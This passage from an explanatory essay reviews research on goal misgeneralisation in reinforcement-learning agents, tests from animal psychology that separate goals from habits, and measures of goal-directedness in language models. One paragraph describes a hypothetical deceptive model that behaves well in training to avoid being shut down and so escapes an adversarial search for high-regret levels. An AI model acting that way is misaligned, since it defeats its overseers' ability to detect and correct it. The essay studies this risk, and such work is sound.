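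An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost no difference in reward between a visible coin and an invisible one.

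When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agents could find coins anywhere. A network of this kind can therefore learn to go for the coin. These results don't quite show that the original agents were capable of it in Shah and colleagues' sense, because that would require retraining those agents and seeing how quickly they learned.

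It is also a little uncertain whether the agents were trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far, which favours "move right". But the network has a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

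The misdirected behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so CoinRun is good evidence that training can produce a skilful agent with the wrong target, but not that the target changes with the seed. If agents from every seed make the same mistake, the training method seems to favour one solution quite strongly.

### A thousand agents in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in its way. It seemed to choose its target by colour more than shape. Again, several seeds gave the same result.

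Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agent could not always see the objects. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. This made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. In many trials the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the red line.

They built a simpler, five-by-five version of the maze, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

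A typical experiment used 100 agents trained with different seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects, and plotted it as a dot on a chart with two scores:

- Preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reached a particular object first.
- Competence is the average number of steps it took to reach either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took about 96.

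Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat 80 per cent as a full preference, since an agent may step on one object on its way to the other. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, a 20 per cent preference for one object is a full preference for the other.

| Training target | Background | Choice in the test | Result across 100 seeds |
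|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several competent agents had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others the gem, mostly with no loss of competence |
| Yellow line | Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost competence |
| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many agents showing no strong preference |
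| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The second row is the clearest case of equally capable agents pursuing different targets. All of them had learned to reach yellow lines and still moved efficiently, but the seed determined whether they went to a green line or a yellow gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to the way computers store colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and a low value in the blue. A network can therefore learn to detect a yellow line mainly from the red grid or mainly from the green one, and training does not strongly favour either.

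Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with the black mazes. A red line on black does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on green should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. In a regression, an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The relationship is fairly strong, but weaker than they expected.

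In a larger experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-2505 showed no colour preference and was highly competent on every pair. Two others seemed to ignore the blue grid. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were a single pure colour, and it especially preferred purple lines. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent.

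Agent-439's preference is too strong to be an accident of testing, even though a search through so many agents and tests is bound to turn up something unusual. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so the sampling error on a preference is under two percentage points. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Agent-439 may also be less unusual than it looks. A yellow line does not appear in the blue grid, so an agent that relied on blue would choose the white gem too.

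In these experiments, the seed changed the training mazes as well as the network's starting weights. In the BERT study, every copy learned from the same sentences, so the data could not explain why they differed. The mazes might explain why these agents differed, because one agent could happen to meet more mazes in which the red grid was the easier one to use. A developer who repeated the procedure would get agents with different preferences, but we can't say that the starting weights are responsible. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to keep the mazes fixed while changing the weights, and then do the reverse.

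### A different goal or a different detector?

Perhaps the maze agents share the goal of reaching the object that earned reward in training, and the seed affects only how they recognise it. Suppose two people go to a station to meet the same visitor. One knows that she has a red coat, and the other that she has a large suitcase. If she has lent her coat to a friend and left her suitcase at home, the two may walk up to different strangers, although both came to meet her.

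On this view, the agents should agree whenever the original target is present and disagree about objects that match it only in part. They should become lost or indifferent when their cue is missing or both objects have it. Better perception should remove the disagreement.

The other view is that the agents do have different goals. Someone who greets a stranger by mistake finds out, apologises and keeps looking, which shows that the coat was only a clue. A maze agent never gets the chance to correct itself, because its episode ends when it reaches an object. If brightness in the red grid is all that guides it, then "reach whatever is bright in red" describes its aim at least as well as "reach the yellow line". This view predicts that an agent will keep choosing the same object from new starting points and around new obstacles, even when it can detect both objects perfectly well.

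The regression supports the first view, and so does the loss of competence when the line was blue, since a change of goal alone should not make an agent slower. But a simple account based on colour grids leaves several things unexplained. For example, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that used only that grid and ignored shape should not prefer either one. Many agents preferred the line, so shape must have mattered to them as well.

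Agent-8894 is even harder to explain. It learned on yellow lines and preferred a green line to a red line, which suggests that it relied on green. If so, it should have preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but it preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned the line's shape and also had a weaker preference for green. An agent like this seems to detect all three objects and rank them, which fits the second view better.

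The last row of the table is also puzzling, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain it. They expected every agent to learn the same thing, because a red line on a black background appears only in the red grid. In that grid, a yellow line looks exactly like the red line the agents had learned to find, so an agent that chose the red gem over the yellow line must have been responding to something else, probably the green in the yellow. They mention that agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue ones, perhaps because the agents mistook them for walls. If some agents avoided green more than others, that might explain the split, which would again be a difference in perception.

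We might try to settle whether agents pursue different targets by checking whether each agent's choices are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions matched the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of cases. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only ever had one object to find.

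Consistent preferences do not help us decide whether an agent has a goal or follows a detector that measures how closely an object resembles the training target. We would expect them from an agent with a goal, but the detector gives every object a score, so an agent that followed it would choose just as consistently.

Brown and Young used only one seed for each sequence of training tasks, so their results can't show how much the seed matters. However, they found that training history affects which features agents prefer. Agents trained to find one object and then another still favoured features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the tasks could change the final preferences considerably. This path dependence was modest, though, since a model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it. Shape also influenced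 these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, so the feature an agent follows evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

These results do not settle the question, which would require a test in which an agent learns that the object it is heading for is no longer worth reaching, as in the outcome devaluation experiments psychologists run on animals.

If the agent turned away from the cue, the cue was only a clue to the agent's target. Even then, "reach the yellow line" and "reach what is bright in red" may never have been distinct goals for the agent. Whether they were depends on whether goals have exact contents, which is disputed.

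Whether the agents differ in their goals or only in perception matters for the counting argument. If they differ only in perception, their disagreement should shrink as models get better at recognising things, but if they have different goals, greater ability would only make each agent better at pursuing its own.

### When training leaves the wrong target open

In CoinRun, a few levels with a misplaced coin were enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when this is the case. In their main example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training. A level distinguishes the two goals if an agent can do as well as possible by the proxy and still do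 badly by the true goal.

Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and suppose that the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the other levels, and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average reward V in training therefore satisfies

$$V(\text{corner}) \ge V(\text{best}) - \alpha$$

Real training stops a little short of the best possible average. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce the mouse that goes to the corner. For example, if 1 per cent of levels distinguish the goals and training gets within 2 per cent of the best score, training may still produce this mouse, even if it earns nothing on those levels.

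If no training level distinguishes the goals, even a perfectly trained agent could pursue either one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume that two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, and that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. The method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new settings.

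Both results are about what training could produce, and neither gives a probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias, and the strict counting argument also leaves it out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to change what training aims for. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward it actually gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it:

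$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here π is the agent's way of acting, Λ is the adversary's mixture of levels and G is the expected regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is within reach but away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing levels like that. An ideal mouse would have no regret on any level, so a mouse within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. The proof holds however rare the distinguishing levels were initially, but it assumes that the adversary can find or build them and that the reward is correct on those levels.

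The experiments used three grid worlds: the corner maze, a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and a maze where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. Standard training on a fixed mixture needed about 10 per cent to avoid the proxy in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares.

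The best method combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of regret. It was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. But the calculation requires knowing the best possible score on each level, which is rarely available outside toy problems. With regret estimated from the mouse's best score so far, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the key maze. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels there, so the mouse seldom gets a high score by luck, and the estimate understates its regret.

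When there were no distinguishing levels, the adversary helped only if its edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages across seeds, so their curves do not show whether some seeds pursued the cheese and others the corner when the share of distinguishing levels was near the threshold.

These results suggest that some disagreement between seeds could reflect gaps in the training levels, which better training might close. They are less reassuring about scheming. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical deceptive model that behaves well in training because it knows that its designers may otherwise shut it down. Such a model would have low regret on any level where it expected bad behaviour to get it shut down, so an adversary searching for high regret would not expose it there.

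### Scoring competence and preference separately

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that researchers can reliably tell a wrong goal from a missing ability. She argues that in realistic settings the two often occur together. For example, the classifier that learned to look for rulers is also bad at finding cancer. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher interviewed for the review, says the systems in the existing examples may just be "following the wrong heuristic". Hadshar concludes that these examples prove only that the systems behave as if they were pursuing a wrong goal.

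Experimenters can score competence and preference separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three scores: reward on ordinary levels, reward for the true goal on levels that distinguish it from the proxy, and performance on the proxy in those same levels. The first score stayed high in nearly every case. When the second fell, the third rose, whereas a mouse that had simply lost competence would have done badly on both. The key maze had no clean proxy score, so they used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

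This is good evidence that the agents were not generally incompetent, but weaker evidence that they did not lack one particular ability. An average of 4 steps shows that an agent can reach one of the two objects quickly, but not that it could have reached the other. An agent that cannot detect red lines will go straight to the yellow gem every time, so it will score well on competence and show a full preference for the gem.

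The two scores are not entirely independent either. In the choice between a red and a green line, agents that preferred red lost some competence, while those that preferred green did not. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about agents that set and then evaluate their own targets. Judging whether a target is within reach is an ability, so an agent that judges this badly can choose a bad target.

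A more specific check is to put the rejected object in the maze alone. If the agent wanders for 96 steps, it probably can't detect the object, and its earlier choice was not much of a preference. If it reaches the object in 4 steps, it can find both objects and still favours one of them. That would rule out the simplest kind of missing ability, though the agent might still be following whichever cue is stronger.

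## What separates a goal from a heuristic?

Psychologists who study animals say an action has a goal if the animal performs it because it values an outcome and believes the action will bring that outcome about. A habit, the nearest thing in animals to a heuristic, depends only on a cue. The two can look identical, so experimenters change the value of the outcome, or the link between the action and the outcome, and see whether the animal adjusts. The same tests could reveal more about the maze agents than a choice between two objects can, although no single test is conclusive.

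### Two conditions for a goal

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed, which are described in *GOALIATH*, a later paper on theories of goals. The animal must show that it knows how its action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that the animal must combine the two. A rat may know that a lever brings food and want food, but still fail to put these together when it acts.

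Experimenters can't observe a rat's beliefs. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that they can say whether behaviour was goal-directed only after a test, and that they infer from the result that the rat knew what its action would lead to. Researchers are in much the same position with a neural network, at least while they study only its behaviour.

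### Making the outcome worthless

The standard test is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) carried it out on hungry rats in three steps.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that came free, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food.
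3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything, and the experimenters counted the presses.

Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In a second experiment, Adams and Dickinson alternated the two foods within each session and got the same result.

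In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats ate sucrose pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they developed an aversion to the pellets and ate fewer of them.

No food should arrive in the third step, because even a rat pressing out of habit could then learn on the spot that pressing now produced something nasty. This happened in *Stimulus control of habits*, where rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others when no pellets came, and less once pellets did. When a rat presses less without receiving any food, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

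Devaluation sometimes makes no difference to how much a rat presses, and experimenters then call the pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when rats are free to press throughout a long session. When rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, their pressing still depended on the value of the food after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The predictability of the food seems to explain the difference, since rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned it in only half of the tones did not. Dickinson had earlier proposed that habits form because a well-practised animal no longer notices any connection between how much it presses and how much it earns. On either account, the same press can be goal-directed in one rat and habitual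 in another, and the rats' performance in training would not show which was which.

A rat might also fail the test even though it has a goal. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose and then became ill once. They went on pressing as before unless they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. It seems that the rats had a goal but didn't yet know that the sucrose had become unpleasant. Another researcher found that a single illness was enough, so the second taste isn't always necessary.

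Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one illness, the rats performed less of the second action but no less of the first. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action too. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the action closest to the food is partly a Pavlovian response, a learned reaction to signs that food is near. If so, an animal can pass a devaluation test on the last step of a task without considering what that step would achieve.

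### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The companion test, which psychologists call contingency degradation, makes the action useless without changing the value of the outcome. In the typical version, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then starts giving it the same food whether or not it presses. The animal still wants the food but gains nothing by pressing. If it was pressing because it believed that pressing brought food, it should press less, and animals generally do.

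*Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding* describes a more controlled version with two holes that an animal can poke with its nose. In one session only the first hole is open, and for 25 minutes poking it earns pellets. In another session only the second hole is open, and pellets arrive at the same rate whatever the animal does. The next day both holes are open and no pellets come. An animal that prefers the first hole counts as goal-directed, and one that uses both equally counts as habitual.

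Matching the rate gives the animal as much food near one hole as near the other. But the animal could still come to prefer the first hole without any belief about consequences, because pokes in the second would often have gone unrewarded, and this alone might have weakened the response. Devaluation is a cleaner test because the animal never performs the action while the experimenter is devaluing the food. With language models, researchers can try to change a belief about consequences more directly, by telling the model something new.

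### Why passing is not enough

An agent that passes the devaluation test may have foreseen where its action would lead, noticed that the outcome was no longer worth having and decided against acting. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simpler process would give the same result.

An agent with a successor representation stores, for each situation it can be in, how often it expects to visit every other situation soon afterwards. It stores the reward in each situation separately. In a simplified form of the formula in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the agent judges a situation *s* by

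$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where *s'* is a later situation, *M*(*s*, *s'*) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to it, with distant visits counting for less, and *R*(*s'*) is the reward there. When an outcome loses its value, the agent has to change only one number in *R*, and every judgement that depends on it changes too. But *M* is a summary of past journeys. If a door closes, *M* stays wrong until the agent has made enough new journeys to correct it.

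Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that separates this process from real planning. People learned two sequences of pictures. One ran from picture 1 through picture 3 to picture 5, which paid $10. The other ran from picture 2 through picture 4 to picture 6, which paid $1. In a relearning phase, participants saw only the later part of each sequence. For one group, the payments had swapped, so that picture 5 paid $1 and picture 6 paid $10. For the other group, only the routes had swapped, so that picture 3 led to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. Everyone then chose between picture 1 and picture 2, and the right choice for both groups was now picture 2.

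A learner that stores only the total value of each starting picture gets both versions wrong, because it never saw pictures 1 and 2 during relearning. A learner that plans with an up-to-date model gets both right. A learner with a successor representation still expects picture 1 to lead to picture 5 and picture 2 to lead to picture 6. If we ignore the discount for distance, it calculates:

- After the payments swap, picture 1 is worth $1 and picture 2 is worth $10, so it chooses correctly.
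- After the routes swap, picture 1 is worth $10 and picture 2 is worth $1, so it chooses wrongly.

The participants adapted to both changes but did significantly better when the payments had swapped. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use a mixture of planning and stored predictions. The earlier devaluation experiments had changed only rewards, so they could not distinguish planning from stored predictions. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast for animals, and lists changes to the consequences of actions as a classic test separate from devaluation.

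An agent with a successor representation seems to be an intermediate case between having a goal and following a heuristic. It meets the desire criterion because its choices depend on what the outcome is currently worth. It only partly meets the belief criterion because its beliefs about where its actions lead date from training. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", which seems reasonable.

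A schemer would have to notice when behaving well stopped serving its plans. An agent whose predictions only summarise its past journeys would be bad at this, even if it cared a great deal about some outcome. A seed study that used only devaluation could therefore show that models value different things without showing that any of them could pursue those things by new means.

### Devaluation for language-model agents

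In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose running the devaluation experiment on a language-model agent. They want to know whether such an agent could help psychiatrists study compulsive behaviour, but most of the design would also suit a seed study.

Two identical copies of an agent learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenters then make one of the outcomes worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. They test both copies without feedback, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld the food. If only the copy with long training keeps responding, that suggests a habit. If both copies keep responding and neither has learned which response earned which outcome, the cause is more likely to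 be weak goal-directed control.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model could produce the expected pattern by imitating text. Its training data include descriptions of habits and of how people behave once a reward loses its value. An agent that stops responding after being told that its points are worthless may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that no study of a machine trained on text had ruled it out by a test.

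They propose two checks. If the experimenters change the agent's behaviour by giving it a text, other language models can read the same text and forecast what a person would do. If the forecasts are correct, the result doesn't show whether the agent really changed or was only imitating. If the change comes from training, the experimenters can use a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, given a written account of the training history in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, reading about the training had the same effect as undergoing it. The experimenters must first confirm that the copy can use such an account.

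Even with these checks, Schulz and Scheuber do not think behaviour would settle much, because devaluation tasks are simple and an agent can solve them in many ways. They put more weight on silencing the network's pathway from cue to response, which researchers can do only if they can find one.

Imitation may be a smaller problem for a comparison of seeds. Suppose researchers fine-tune one language model several times with different seeds, and only some of the copies stop responding after devaluation. All the copies learned from the same text and received the same prompt, so the text alone can't explain why they differ. But imitation could still explain what each copy is doing, because fine-tuning might have led one copy to imitate a sensible character and another a stubborn one. Schulz and Scheuber list imitated characters as an explanation that needs its own test.

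### Four agents in a corridor

An invented example shows how the tests work together. Researchers train four agents in a corridor. Each agent starts in the middle, the food is always at the right end, and all four reach it every time.

- The food-seeker wants food and can work out how to get to it.
- The right-end-seeker wants to reach the right end and can work out how to get there. It has no interest in food.
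- The press-right agent follows a rule, which is to press "right" at every step.
- The poor navigator wants food, but pressing "right" is the only way it knows of getting any.

The researchers then run three tests. In the first they move the food to the left end, where all the agents can see it. In the second they leave the food at the right end and block the corridor, but open a side passage around the barrier. In the third they make the food worthless, as Adams and Dickinson did, and put the agents back in the original corridor without any food.

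| Agent | Food moved to the left end | Corridor blocked, with a detour | Food made worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker | Goes left | Takes the detour | Stays put |
| Right-end-seeker | Goes right | Takes the detour | Goes right |
| Press-right agent | Goes right | Pushes against the barrier | Goes right |
| Poor navigator | Goes right | Pushes against the barrier | Stays put |

Each test has only two possible results, so no single test can separate all four agents. Moving the food distinguishes the food-seeker from the other three, which all respond alike. The barrier separates the agents that can find a new route from those that can't, but it doesn't show what any of them wants. Making the food worthless identifies the two agents that want food, but doesn't distinguish the competent one from the incompetent one. The second and third tests together separate all four, because each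 agent gives a different pair of results. Combining the first test with either of the others still leaves two agents indistinguishable.

Most seed studies measure something like the first column, which is accuracy after a single change. If the four agents came from four seeds, the food-seeker and the poor navigator would behave differently when the food moves, although they have the same goal. The right-end-seeker and the poor navigator would behave the same way, although their goals are different. So comparing two seeds on one test doesn't show whether they have the same goal.

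Real agents would be harder to sort. An agent with a successor representation that was trained by always going right would stay put when the food became worthless. It would push against the barrier at first, because it would still expect to arrive at the right-hand end. It might well ignore food on the left too, since Carvalho and colleagues explain that such a learner can overlook rewards in places it seldom visits. It would behave much like the poor navigator, and we might be able to tell them apart only by giving both more experience of the new layout.

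### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

The corridor agents always do the same thing, whereas real agents often behave a little randomly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score that allows for this. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The score measures how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

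The first step is to choose a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it would be. The second is to work out how an agent pursuing *U* would behave at each possible level of success, from hopeless to perfect. Many ways of behaving could produce the same level of success, so MacDermott and colleagues take the most random one, which assumes the least about the agent. The score uses whichever of these predictions fits best:

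$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the agent's actual way of acting, *D* is a decision, Pa_D is what the agent observes before making it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. Π is the set of predicted ways of acting, one for each level of success.

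In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and moves one way or the other. Suppose that it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese, and with natural logarithms its average score is

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A random guess scores log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

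The same calculation works for the first move in the corridor. During training the food is always on the right, so the food-seeker and the press-right agent both go towards it every time and score 0.69 for the goal of getting food. If the researchers put the food on each side equally often, the food-seeker still scores 0.69. The press-right agent moves towards the food only half the time, so predicting its move from the food's location is no better than guessing, and its score falls to 0.

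The researchers have to vary the position of the food. If they always put it on the left, the press-right agent would always move away from it and would score 0.69 again, because the formula gives perfect avoidance the same score as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance would fix this.

They acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measures it. It therefore can't distinguish two seeds that behave alike in training, however different their goals are. The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they include the agent's own actions, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because it can count as wanting to do whatever it does. The press-right agent would then have the goal of pressing "right", an empty description of the kind that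 the distinction between goals and heuristics is meant to exclude.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent heads for a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score of a perfect agent also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They then searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal. The best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the agent had been rewarded for reaching.

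The first of these results makes low scores ambiguous. An agent may act almost at random because it doesn't care about the outcome or because it lacks the skill to bring it about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about behavioural measures in general, that consistent failure may reflect limited ability.

### Allowing for ability

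Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability. They estimate how well a model could do a task if it used all its relevant abilities, then compare this with how well it actually does:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{A - B}{C - B}$$

*A* is the model's average result on the task, *B* is the average result of acting at random, and *C* is the best average result an agent with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

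Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow an average of 17.2, and its towers actually average 16.1. Its score is (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model whose abilities allowed only 16.1 would score 1 for the same average height.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error of about 10 per cent. They set four tasks and tested the abilities behind them separately:

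| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action went wrong and a 20 per cent chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
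| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

They used each model's results on the separate abilities to simulate how it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

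Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor tower.

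More capable models did not always score higher on goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they scored lower because they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

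They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement helped, but the model still performed well below what its abilities would have allowed.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. On three of the tasks, some models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. The scores also concern only the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been careless, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly, which would be a kind of goal. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

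### What a comparison of seeds would need

Neither group compared models trained from different seeds. Everitt and colleagues ran the test 30 times on one trained model, which shows how much that model's results vary but not how other training runs would have turned out.

To apply both measures to the maze agents, researchers would first list the outcomes an agent might be pursuing, such as reaching a line or reaching something yellow. They would then build mazes where these outcomes require different moves, and calculate each seed's MEG score for each outcome. They would need to run the agents in these mazes, because MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't work on recorded behaviour alone.

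Each seed would also need its own ability tests, since Tartaglini and colleagues found that seeds can differ in ability. Such tests are harder to design for the maze agents than for a language model, because nobody can instruct a maze agent to find the red line. The researchers could instead reward a copy of the agent for reaching the line and see how quickly it learned, leaving the original unchanged for the other tests. If an agent has no relevant ability, the numerator and denominator of Everitt and colleagues' formula are both zero, and the score is undefined. An undefined score is probably right in this case, since an agent that cannot affect an outcome gives no evidence about whether it has that outcome as a goal.

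With only 30 runs per seed, two agents that both tend to choose the gem about half the time could also differ by 25 percentage points through luck. A hundred seeds make 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of those would differ significantly at the usual 5 per cent level even if all the agents were identical. Testing each agent on 1,000 mazes, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, would make the differences due to luck small, but researchers would still have to allow for the number of pairs they compare.

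If two seeds could both reach either object, scored highly for different ones, found their way around new obstacles and stopped pursuing their own object when it lost its value, it would be hard to describe them as following different heuristics. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that every behavioural measure depends on what its designers assume about goals and agents. Comparing seeds reduces this problem, because the same assumptions apply to all of them, but the list of possible outcomes may still be incomplete. MacDermott and colleagues warn that an agent can score misleadingly low if it pursues an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

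## Can behaviour alone settle which goal a network has?

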